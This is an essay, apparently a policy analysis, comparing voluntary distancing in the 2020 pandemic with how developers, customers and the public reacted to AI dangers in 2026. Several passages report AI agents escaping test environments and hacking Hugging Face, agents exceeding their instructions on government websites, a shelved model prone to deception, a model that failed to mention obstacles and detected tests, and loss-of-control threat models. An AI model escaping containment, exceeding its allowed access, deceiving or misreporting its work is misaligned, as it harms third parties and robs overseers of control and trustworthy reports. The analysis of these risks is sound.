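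Even if people do most of the distancing themselves, a small further cut in contacts can decide whether infections grow or shrink. Suppose transmission is proportional to contact, R starts at 2.8, and voluntary distancing removes 60 per cent of contacts. R is then 2.8 × 0.40 = 1.12, and infections grow. If an order removes another seven percentage points, R is 2.8 × 0.33 = 0.92, and infections decline.

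After six generations of infection, or about six weeks, every 100 new infections grow to 197 without the order and fall to 62 with it. The difference is threefold, although the order accounts for only about a tenth of the total cut in contacts. *The Amateur Epidemiologist II*, a blog post about the American lockdowns, makes the same argument with an R that falls from 1.1 to 0.9.

The seven points matter much less when voluntary distancing leaves R far from 1.

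| Voluntary cut in contacts | R without the order | R with seven more points | New infections in the sixth generation, per 100 at the start | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.24 | 2.04 | 12,600 without, 7,300 with | 85% without, 81% with |
| 60% | 1.12 | 0.92 | 197 without, 62 with | 21% without, almost none with |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 3 without, fewer than 1 with | Almost none either way |

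The last column assumes that R changes only as people become immune. The share infected, z, then solves z = 1 − e^(−Rz). With a voluntary cut of 20 per cent, the order delays the epidemic by about five days, which could help hospitals prepare, but most people still catch the virus. With a voluntary cut of 80 per cent, infections disappear quickly with or without the order.

American stay-at-home orders may not have achieved the seven-point cut in contacts in this example, because Goolsbee and Syverson's 7 per cent was a share of the remaining visits. If an order removes 7 per cent of the remaining 40 contacts in every 100, R falls from 1.12 to 1.04. Infections would still grow, but the sixth generation would have about a third fewer new ones, which is a worthwhile reduction.

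The threshold also moves if transmission depends on the square of activity, as Farboodi and colleagues assume. A voluntary cut of 60 per cent in activity would then bring R down from 2.8 to 0.45, so no order would be needed to stop growth. A cut of about 40 per cent would bring R to 1, and the extra seven points would matter most for a population whose voluntary cut fell just short of 40 per cent.

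The illustration also assumes that people stay as careful after the order as before. In Cochrane's model they would relax as infections fell, until R returned to 1. With R₀ at 2.8, an order that reduces contacts from 40 to 33 in every 100 would then lower the eventual level of infections by only about a fifth. The threefold difference could still appear in the first few weeks if people were slow to relax. So how long an order's benefit lasts depends partly on whether people keep up their own precautions.

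### Caution that follows deaths

In Cochrane's first model, people know how many others are infectious. Nobody knew that in March 2020, so he also tried a version in which people respond to daily deaths. In this version, infections rise far beyond the steady level before deaths frighten people, who then cut their contacts so sharply that infections fall quickly. When deaths fall too, people relax and a second wave begins. Each wave is smaller than the last, and R again approaches 1.

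Waiting for deaths before taking precautions is dangerous because deaths lag behind infections. Suppose infections double every four days, one infection in a hundred is fatal, and death always comes exactly three weeks after infection. When a city of a million people reaches one death a day, it has had about six deaths in total. Three weeks earlier, it had about 100 new infections a day. It now has about 3,800 a day, and some 22,000 people have caught the virus. Even if nobody else caught it, more than 200 of them would still die.

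Deaths would then keep rising for three weeks after infections stopped, so people would see things getting worse while their caution was working. In a real epidemic infections fall more gradually, but people still see the effect of their caution late.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, studied this delay with a model in which people respond to deaths. They modeled a city of 10 million where R starts at 3 and transmission halves at 50 deaths a day. If people react fairly sharply around that level, deaths settle at about 70 a day. When they added a hospital stay of 7 to 28 days before death, deaths rose and fell around the plateau, with larger swings for longer stays. *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory* (2025) reports that models with delayed reactions can produce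 repeated waves even without seasons or fading immunity.

The idea that people become more cautious after deaths is older than COVID-19. According to *Nash SIR* (2020), Bootsma and Ferguson assumed in 2007 that people in the 1918 influenza pandemic avoided one another more when more people in their community had recently died.

However, people in 2020 didn't respond only to the death count. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's movement data in 17 American states and found that people began to move around more before deaths peaked in all but Washington and New York. They suggest that people grew tired of distancing, and that masks and other precautions may have made each meeting safer. People may also have looked ahead. Cochrane points out that a high death rate can mean the worst danger has passed, so sensible people might be most careful while deaths are rising and relax once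 the rise slows.

Better information can shorten the delay, as news from Italy probably did for Americans in early March. Cochrane suggests publicising hospital admissions, which rise earlier than deaths, and testing enough people at random to show how common the virus is locally.

Even perfect information would not make self-interested people act early. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, everyone knows exactly how widespread the virus is, yet they hardly change their behaviour until about 0.1 per cent of the population is infectious, or roughly 330,000 people in the United States.

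## AI developers, customers and the public acting before the law in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, each held back a model it considered too risky to release, and OpenAI twice paused training, though no federal law required any of this. A developer bears only part of the danger it creates, like a healthy young person who went to a party in March 2020, so it matters whom these decisions protected and what prompted them.

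### What the law required

By early December Congress had passed no law on the most capable models. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the AI policy news site Transformer describes three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Some states had gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company's own promises can have some legal force there. In May OpenAI (2026) published a document that matched its practices to the California law and an EU code of practice, and said that some of its internal practices went beyond legal requirements.

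The EU has broader powers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

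### Anthropic's restricted model

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the first members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

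Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to more than 40 organisations, according to Startup Intros (2026). The credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, because their value is based on the price of using the model, not the cost of running it. The sales Anthropic gave up by not offering the model more widely are harder to estimate.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Claude Mythos to advertise it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure that it was much better at finding them. The programmer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, thought restricting access to it was necessary, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security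 researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems check each request, and an older, weaker model answers those that concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or that look like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one.

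Users bore some of the burden of these precautions. Most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to the weaker model, and business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

Three days after the release, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards offered to selected organisations. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this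 kind.

The government was apparently concerned about a possible way around the safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. It later restored access. The episode shows that the government could force a company to withdraw a model without any new law on AI, though it doesn't show who was right about the danger.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI stopped some of its research, then restarted it piece by piece under tighter security. OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

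OpenAI writes that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no monetary figure. It estimates that the AI systems that now check its models for dangerous behaviour need additional computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the activity they monitor.

On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI slowed work on Astra until suitable safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own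 safety framework required the slowdown.

The delay was short. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, with a wider release to follow. OpenAI had still fallen somewhat behind its competitors. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observes that by then OpenAI was releasing models less often than its rivals.

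OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a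 private company should not be the one to make it.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked it. The accompanying safety document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), says the model also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. That weakens the evidence from the tests, because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

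OpenAI lost an upgrade and a few weeks by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout, so it gave up much less than it would have by withdrawing its main product.

### Attempts to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals without making the world much safer. In July senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research.

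On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said the same day that they agreed. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls this a rare moment of agreement but notes that other forces were still pushing for faster development. One was Nvidia, which sells the chips AI developers use. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive argued against any slowdown and advised companies to "run as fast as you can".

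Competition law makes such cooperation risky, because rivals generally may not agree to limit what they offer customers. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin work.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the leaders' public statements and earlier contacts together amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

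By themselves, the statements of 12 September are weak evidence of an agreement, since people can support the same idea without promising one another anything. But the lawsuit could discourage the companies from discussing specific limits, which they would have to do to slow down together.

The plaintiffs' lawyer also argues that leaving AI safety to private deals between profit-seeking companies would itself be dangerous. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber published their answers in *AI & Antitrust*.

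By then, the leaders had sacrificed very little by supporting a slowdown. The companies made their larger sacrifices separately. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

### Fear of regulation and other motives

| Act | Whom it mainly protected | Whether fear of regulation explains it |
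|---|---|---|
| Restricting Mythos Preview | Others, whose software had unrepaired flaws | Probably not |
| Safeguards on Fable 5 | Others, though they also let Anthropic sell the model | A little, perhaps |
| OpenAI's first pause | Both | Probably not |
| Slowing GPT-6 Astra | Both | Partly, perhaps |
| OpenAI's second pause | Both | Partly, perhaps |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Both | Partly, perhaps |
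| Leaders' call for a joint slowdown | Both, if it leads to one | No, since several of them wanted regulation |

Outsiders can't observe the companies' motives, so these judgments rest on the timing and on what the companies gained. OpenAI announced its slower pace on 18 August. Little more than a week earlier, according to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had told AI companies to slow down or face action by the Senate. His threat may have influenced the announcement, but it can't have caused the first pause, which began in July. A simpler explanation for that pause is that OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company and might do so again.

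Fear of new federal rules is also a weak explanation because President Trump opposed them. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and said after OpenAI's second pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The export-control order was a more realistic threat. After June every developer knew that the government could take a model offline at short notice, and from August the EU could restrict sales as well. Either power could have made OpenAI more cautious in August and September, though the company didn't give either as a reason.

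Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for binding rules. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to reply that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. In September OpenAI proposed that federal safety rules apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. Such rules would bind OpenAI and its closest rivals, so a company that already planned to spend heavily on safety could gain from them.

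OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as the company's head of global affairs, argues that people and governments won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. An agent that deceives its users or ignores their instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had cared only about its customers. Concern for customers explains less of Anthropic's decision about Mythos, because many of the people Mythos could have harmed were not Anthropic's customers.

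### Customers, insurers and investors

The members of Project Glasswing were among the few customers whose protective action is well documented. They used Mythos to look for flaws in their own software, which protected their businesses and everyone who relied on that software. But they could do this only after Anthropic gave them the model, much as some Seattle companies sent staff home only after the county advised it.

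The four subscribers who sued in September opposed a joint slowdown. They are too few to represent the customers of four companies, but their complaint shows how a customer's interest can conflict with other people's safety. A subscriber gets all the benefit of a better model for the monthly fee but bears only a tiny part of the risk.

An insurer that refuses to cover damage by AI agents protects itself, but it makes other people safer only if its customers then use agents less or supervise them more closely. Researchers would need records of use from before and after the refusal to measure that, and the developers hold many of those records. Surveys are a poor substitute, since someone who tells a pollster that AI is frightening may still use it every day at work. In 2020 researchers could check what people said about distancing against phone records from several companies.

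Investors had been investing more in AI before any of these events. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* gives Anthropic's valuation as $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Both figures are too early to show how investors responded to the Mythos restriction or the summer's accidents. In June, Anthropic was still preparing for a possible stock market listing while calling for a way to slow AI development worldwide, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

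### Students avoiding computer science

The clearest measured change among the public concerned jobs. In autumn 2026 undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12 per cent, although undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years the subject lost 18 per cent of its undergraduates, which implies that the first year's fall was smaller, at about 7 per cent. Graduate programmes lost 27 per cent.

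Press coverage attributes the fall in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. This is plausible, but enrolment figures don't show why students chose another subject. Interest rates and earlier overhiring also affect the number of programming jobs. American graduate programmes also depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers change with visa policy.

If fear of AI did cause much of the fall, students were responding to a risk to their own careers, not to the danger that an AI system might escape human control. A student who chooses nursing instead may improve her own prospects, but she doesn't protect anyone else from a dangerous model. If enough students do the same, fewer people could eventually be able to find and repair the software flaws that such models exploit.

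## Whether the pandemic gives reason to expect a spontaneous reaction to AI dangers

Some writers see the fast reaction of March 2020 as a sign that society will also protect itself against dangers from advanced AI. Others draw the opposite lesson, because governments were slow in those months. Most of them write only about what governments will do, although much of the early distancing in 2020 came from individuals and employers.

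### The argument that society will respond

Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them, which he called "sleepwalk bias". One of his examples is the millennium bug, a fault that made computers misread dates from 2000 onward. It could have done great damage if nobody had repaired the affected systems.

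In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about AI, criticising "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society will ignore the danger until it is too late. That year, while AI was still fairly harmless, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, the British government had announced a summit and leading scientists had warned of extinction. Barnett expected governments to tighten their rules as AI became more powerful, because its abilities would grow noticeably over years and people would have time to study its failures. He estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

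Some of Barnett's evidence has since weakened. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the most capable models. But the forecast covers another eight years. Barnett also worried more about badly designed rules than about a lack of rules. By April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he described himself as more optimistic about AI than most people in his circle and less likely to support heavy regulation.

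In *Warning shots*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) thinks that governments could act without a disaster to prompt them. He expects politicians to treat the risk like a possible war once they understand it, because a single AI accident could kill everyone, including them. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament and then built tens of thousands of warheads.

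David Krueger also reports that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning before and attracted far less attention. The reaction to Coxon supports Krueger's report, but reading about a danger is not the same as taking precautions against it.

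### Krakovna's doubts and the replies

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna was more pessimistic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, advanced AI arrives gradually, and the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. This should let institutions learn from smaller failures, act on warnings and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China, but most did neither.

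She later added that the British government had delayed restrictions against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to "cancel Christmas". Governments reacted faster to Omicron, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an earlier one.

One reply to Krakovna was that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus that doubled every few days but could be fast enough for AI if the danger develops over years. Another reply was that the pandemic resembled a sudden takeoff more than a slow one, because the virus appeared abruptly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing a lot of visible work. Krakovna answered that earlier epidemics had given plenty of warning. She also thought that visible AI might reassure people, since someone with a harmless robot at home may find it hard to believe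 that a more capable one is dangerous.

A more pessimistic reader predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue. The pandemic makes this plausible, since people in Republican and Democratic counties began to behave differently within weeks.

### Private reactions

Krakovna, Barnett and David Krueger all discuss governments, not private precaution. That governments were slow to act in 2020 therefore counts against Barnett's forecast, but the speed of private distancing does little to support it. Schubert meant both private and official responses.

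The fullest discussion of private behaviour is in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), an essay that uses "X-risks" to mean risks of human extinction or permanent collapse. It collects forecasts from early 2020 that proved too gloomy, including one of 190 to 760 million deaths. It says the forecasters went wrong by overlooking that governments and individuals, though they plan badly, respond strongly once a danger is close and relax when it recedes. It also notes that individuals' caution held R near 1 in places where governments did little.

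In its scenario, AI follows a similar course. Warning signs grow for a couple of years, but most people ignore them and learn little from smaller disasters. Then attitudes change suddenly and governments ban some AI development, either just before the crisis or when it is already too late. The outcome depends on how fast the danger grows. The late reaction of March 2020 would have easily stopped the virus if each infected person had at first infected only 1.5 to 2 others, but it would have failed if each had infected eight.

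One reader of the essay replied that people isolated themselves because this "also happened to be a very selfishly effective intervention". If so, the pandemic gives little reason to expect people to take voluntary precautions against dangers they can't escape by protecting themselves.

### Conditions that made distancing likely

The cases from 2020 suggest five conditions under which people protect themselves without an order:

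- **A danger to oneself.** Old people cut back more than the young, who risked little.
- **Visible harm nearby.** Full hospitals in Italy seem to have been near enough for many Americans, who began staying at home before anyone in their own county had died.
- **A known protective act.** Everybody understood how to stay at home, though a cashier could not do it without losing pay.
- **An act that works even if others don't join in.** A person who met nobody was fairly safe however carelessly the neighbours behaved.
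- **Time to react.** People had a few weeks between the first alarming news and the worst of the epidemic.

Nobody has tested this list, and people sometimes act when a condition is missing. Many young people, for example, stayed at home to protect their parents. Companies began repairing their computers when the millennium bug had caused little visible harm, but the other conditions held. Each company faced losses of its own, knew the remedy and the deadline, and gained from making repairs even if others did not.

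The table applies the conditions to four kinds of AI danger, from the point of view of an ordinary person or company.

| Condition | Fraud and cyberattack | Job loss | Misuse, such as an engineered virus | Loss of control over a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to oneself | Yes | Yes, in exposed occupations | Yes, but shared with everyone | Yes, but shared with everyone |
| Visible harm nearby | Often | Yes, but gradual | Not before an attack | Mostly hidden inside companies |
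| Known protective act | Yes | Uncertain | Only after an attack | None for most people |
| Works if others don't join | Largely | Partly | Only against the consequences | No |
| Time to react | Usually | Months or years | Perhaps weeks | Unknown |

#### Fraud and cyberattack

Fraud is the AI danger most like the virus. A person who gets a call from a familiar voice asking for money can hang up and ring back on a number they already have. Companies can patch their software and back up their data. These precautions work even if nobody else takes them, although a criminal may move on to someone less careful.

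People can't protect themselves just by avoiding AI, because someone who has never used a chatbot can still receive a fraudulent call in a cloned voice. "Staying away" therefore has to mean avoiding the fraud itself.

Private precautions have not been enough to make such harms rare. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 296 reported incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or speech). After adjusting for media attention and the spread of the software, it finds that reported harm rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data. The figures come from press reports, so they can't be used to measure how much fraud people avoided by being careful.

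A spontaneous reaction can also do harm. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut a pipeline that supplied fuel to the south-eastern United States because of a ransomware attack on its billing systems. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) describes the queues and panic buying that followed. Each driver had good reason to fill up, but together they probably made the shortage worse.

#### Job loss

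A worker who fears that AI will take her job has a strong personal reason to act, and often has months or years to do so, but it's less clear what she should do. Retraining helps only if the new occupation lasts, and the benefit shrinks as others choose the same one. During the epidemic, by contrast, each person who stayed at home made everybody else safer.

David Krueger thinks job losses could create the political will to stop AI even without an accident. That political will would be a demand for government action, and it might come after most of the jobs had gone. It might also produce rules that protect jobs but do little about systems that escape human control.

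#### Misuse by other people

If someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, people could isolate themselves once it spread, as they did in 2020. But they could do very little before the attack, and boycotting AI companies would not stop someone who already had a suitable model.

The attack might not turn people against AI either. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that investigators might never establish that AI had helped, since they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. If AI then helped to develop a vaccine, the public might want more AI. The article also notes that governments have bought surprisingly little equipment to protect against another pandemic, despite the millions of deaths from COVID-19.

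#### Loss of control

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment and was pursuing the goal of its test, according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). Hugging Face could have had stronger defences, but it could not have avoided the attack by refusing to use OpenAI's models. Its users had even less control. Ordinary security might fail against a much more capable system, and then only the developer could prevent the harm, by not building the system or by containing it.

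The comparison with distancing fails most clearly in what individual action can achieve. When millions of people stayed at home, they directly removed the contacts through which the virus spread. If as many cancelled their chatbot subscriptions, the developer would lose income and might eventually slow down, but the systems it had already built would be no safer.

### Few developers, large liabilities and insurers

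AI development is concentrated, which is an advantage the pandemic response lacked. Controlling the virus required most people to change their behavior, but a few companies decide how to train and release most of the leading AI systems. Those companies also employ security staff who can see a problem before the public does.

Abraham and colleagues compare deepfakes with self-driving cars. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its self-driving operations, several states investigated, and other companies became more careful. The operators were few and easy to identify, and they needed government permits. By contrast, thousands of anonymous users already had copies of deepfake software. Reported deepfake harm fell after TikTok introduced a policy in 2020, but Abraham and colleagues found no such benefit from later international declarations and laws.

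The leading AI models resemble the cars, while models that anyone can download resemble the deepfake software. So restraint by a few companies can do the most good before anyone can download models with the same abilities.

Companies that use AI, and their insurers, also have money at stake. An insurer that refuses cover or charges more can push many customers at once to supervise their AI agents, much as Seattle employers sent thousands of people home. But an insurer's financial interest is limited to the claims it might have to pay, so it has little reason to prevent harm to people who can't claim, or a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

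Liability can give developers themselves a reason to wait. David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to build a system that surpasses people at every kind of work. Success is worth V, development costs I, and π is the chance that the system is safe. The loser gets a share S of the prize, and a catastrophe costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

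first place = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second place = SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer prefers to go first when the first payoff exceeds the second, that is, when the prize V is greater than I / (π(1 − 2S)). The loss from a catastrophe, D, is not in this condition because both developers suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. With invented values of 10 for I, 0.9 for π and 0 for S, the race begins once the prize is worth about 11, whether D is 100 or 1,000. If D is 100, a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until the prize was worth about 33.

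A liability that falls only on the developer who releases an unsafe system doesn't cancel out. A liability of 50 raises the threshold from 11 to about 17, and a liability of 200, which is twice the cost of the catastrophe to each developer, raises it to 33. Tan acknowledges that no company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so the method suits disasters that people survive. He proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they release a system without independent safety certification. A government would have to require this, so the resulting caution would not be spontaneous.

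### Competition and harm that comes without warning

Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race by itself. It might persuade developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that would change only D. But in his formula, a warning that made both developers less confident of safety would have some effect. If π fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the threshold would rise from 11 to 17.

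The model assumes that the loser gets little or nothing and that the rival's system would be just as dangerous. Neither is quite true of companies selling competing products, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026. But those delays set them back by weeks or months and did not lose them the race. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and that two current Anthropic employees publicly supported some of what Coxon said. The usual justification for racing is that no rival would be as responsible, so the careful company should get there first.

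Competition also limits what some developers can achieve by holding back. A virus spreads more slowly when nine people in ten halve their contacts, even if the tenth changes nothing, but if four of five leading developers stop before building a dangerous system, the fifth may still build it. Their restraint still gains time, which is valuable if someone uses it to make the system safer.

Users have little reason to slow AI developers down, because most of the risk falls on other people, as it did when healthy young people went out in 2020.

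The harm may also have no visible early phase. A dangerous ability can appear inside a company before the public knows of it, even though AI is already in wide use, which is why Barnett rejects the old picture of a small team secretly building a superhuman system in a basement. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and even OpenAI didn't notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that people will have even less time to adapt if AI systems take over AI research and greatly accelerate it. Governments would then need to prepare emergency plans in advance.

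Even visible incidents may not alarm people. The writer Gwern, quoted in a reply to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation, because an incident that one person considers a warning may look to another like a small bug that engineers can easily fix. Hospitals full of patients during the pandemic needed much less interpretation. Press reports are also a poor guide to how often AI systems cause harm. For self-driving cars in California, Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between monthly incidents in the press and the collisions that companies had to report by law. People in 2020 could adjust their caution to daily counts of cases and deaths, but no comparable counts exist for most AI dangers.

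Preventing a disaster can make people less careful the next time. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pandemic Ethics* (2020) notes that many people now think the millennium bug was hype, although it disabled spy satellites and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong test results. People who live at the edge of a disaster can also believe they have seen the worst of it. Someone who has read about several escaped AI agents, none of which killed anybody, might similarly conclude that escapes are harmless.

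Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that even a large shock would help. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that humanity might respond to one as badly as it did to COVID-19. This is too pessimistic about private behaviour, which did a lot to slow the virus, but private behaviour would do little against the danger they have in mind.

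Some forecasts of low risk may already assume a strong public reaction. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics of AI extinction would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. This may be because they expect the public to respond forcefully, in which case their estimate would be too low if the public didn't.

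### When a reaction reduces the cost of official delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted attacks cost companies $100 million a month and that a security rule for AI developers would prevent 80 per cent of the damage. If the government introduces it a year late and nobody reacts in the meantime, the delay costs $960 million.

| What companies do during the year | Cost of the government's delay |
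|---|---|
| Nothing | $960 million |
| Halve the damage from the seventh month | $720 million |
| Halve the damage from the first month | $480 million |
| Protect themselves, so that attackers choose other victims | $960 million |

The table assumes that the rule would still prevent 80 per cent of the remaining damage. A reaction that halves the damage after six months reduces the cost of delay by only a quarter. In the last row, companies may spend heavily on security without changing the total damage, because their precautions don't affect the source of the attacks.

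Timing matters even more for loss of control, because if the harm is a single irreversible event, a reaction afterwards prevents none of it. A reaction beforehand would have to change what AI companies build, and most people outside them can influence that only through governments, courts or the companies' income.
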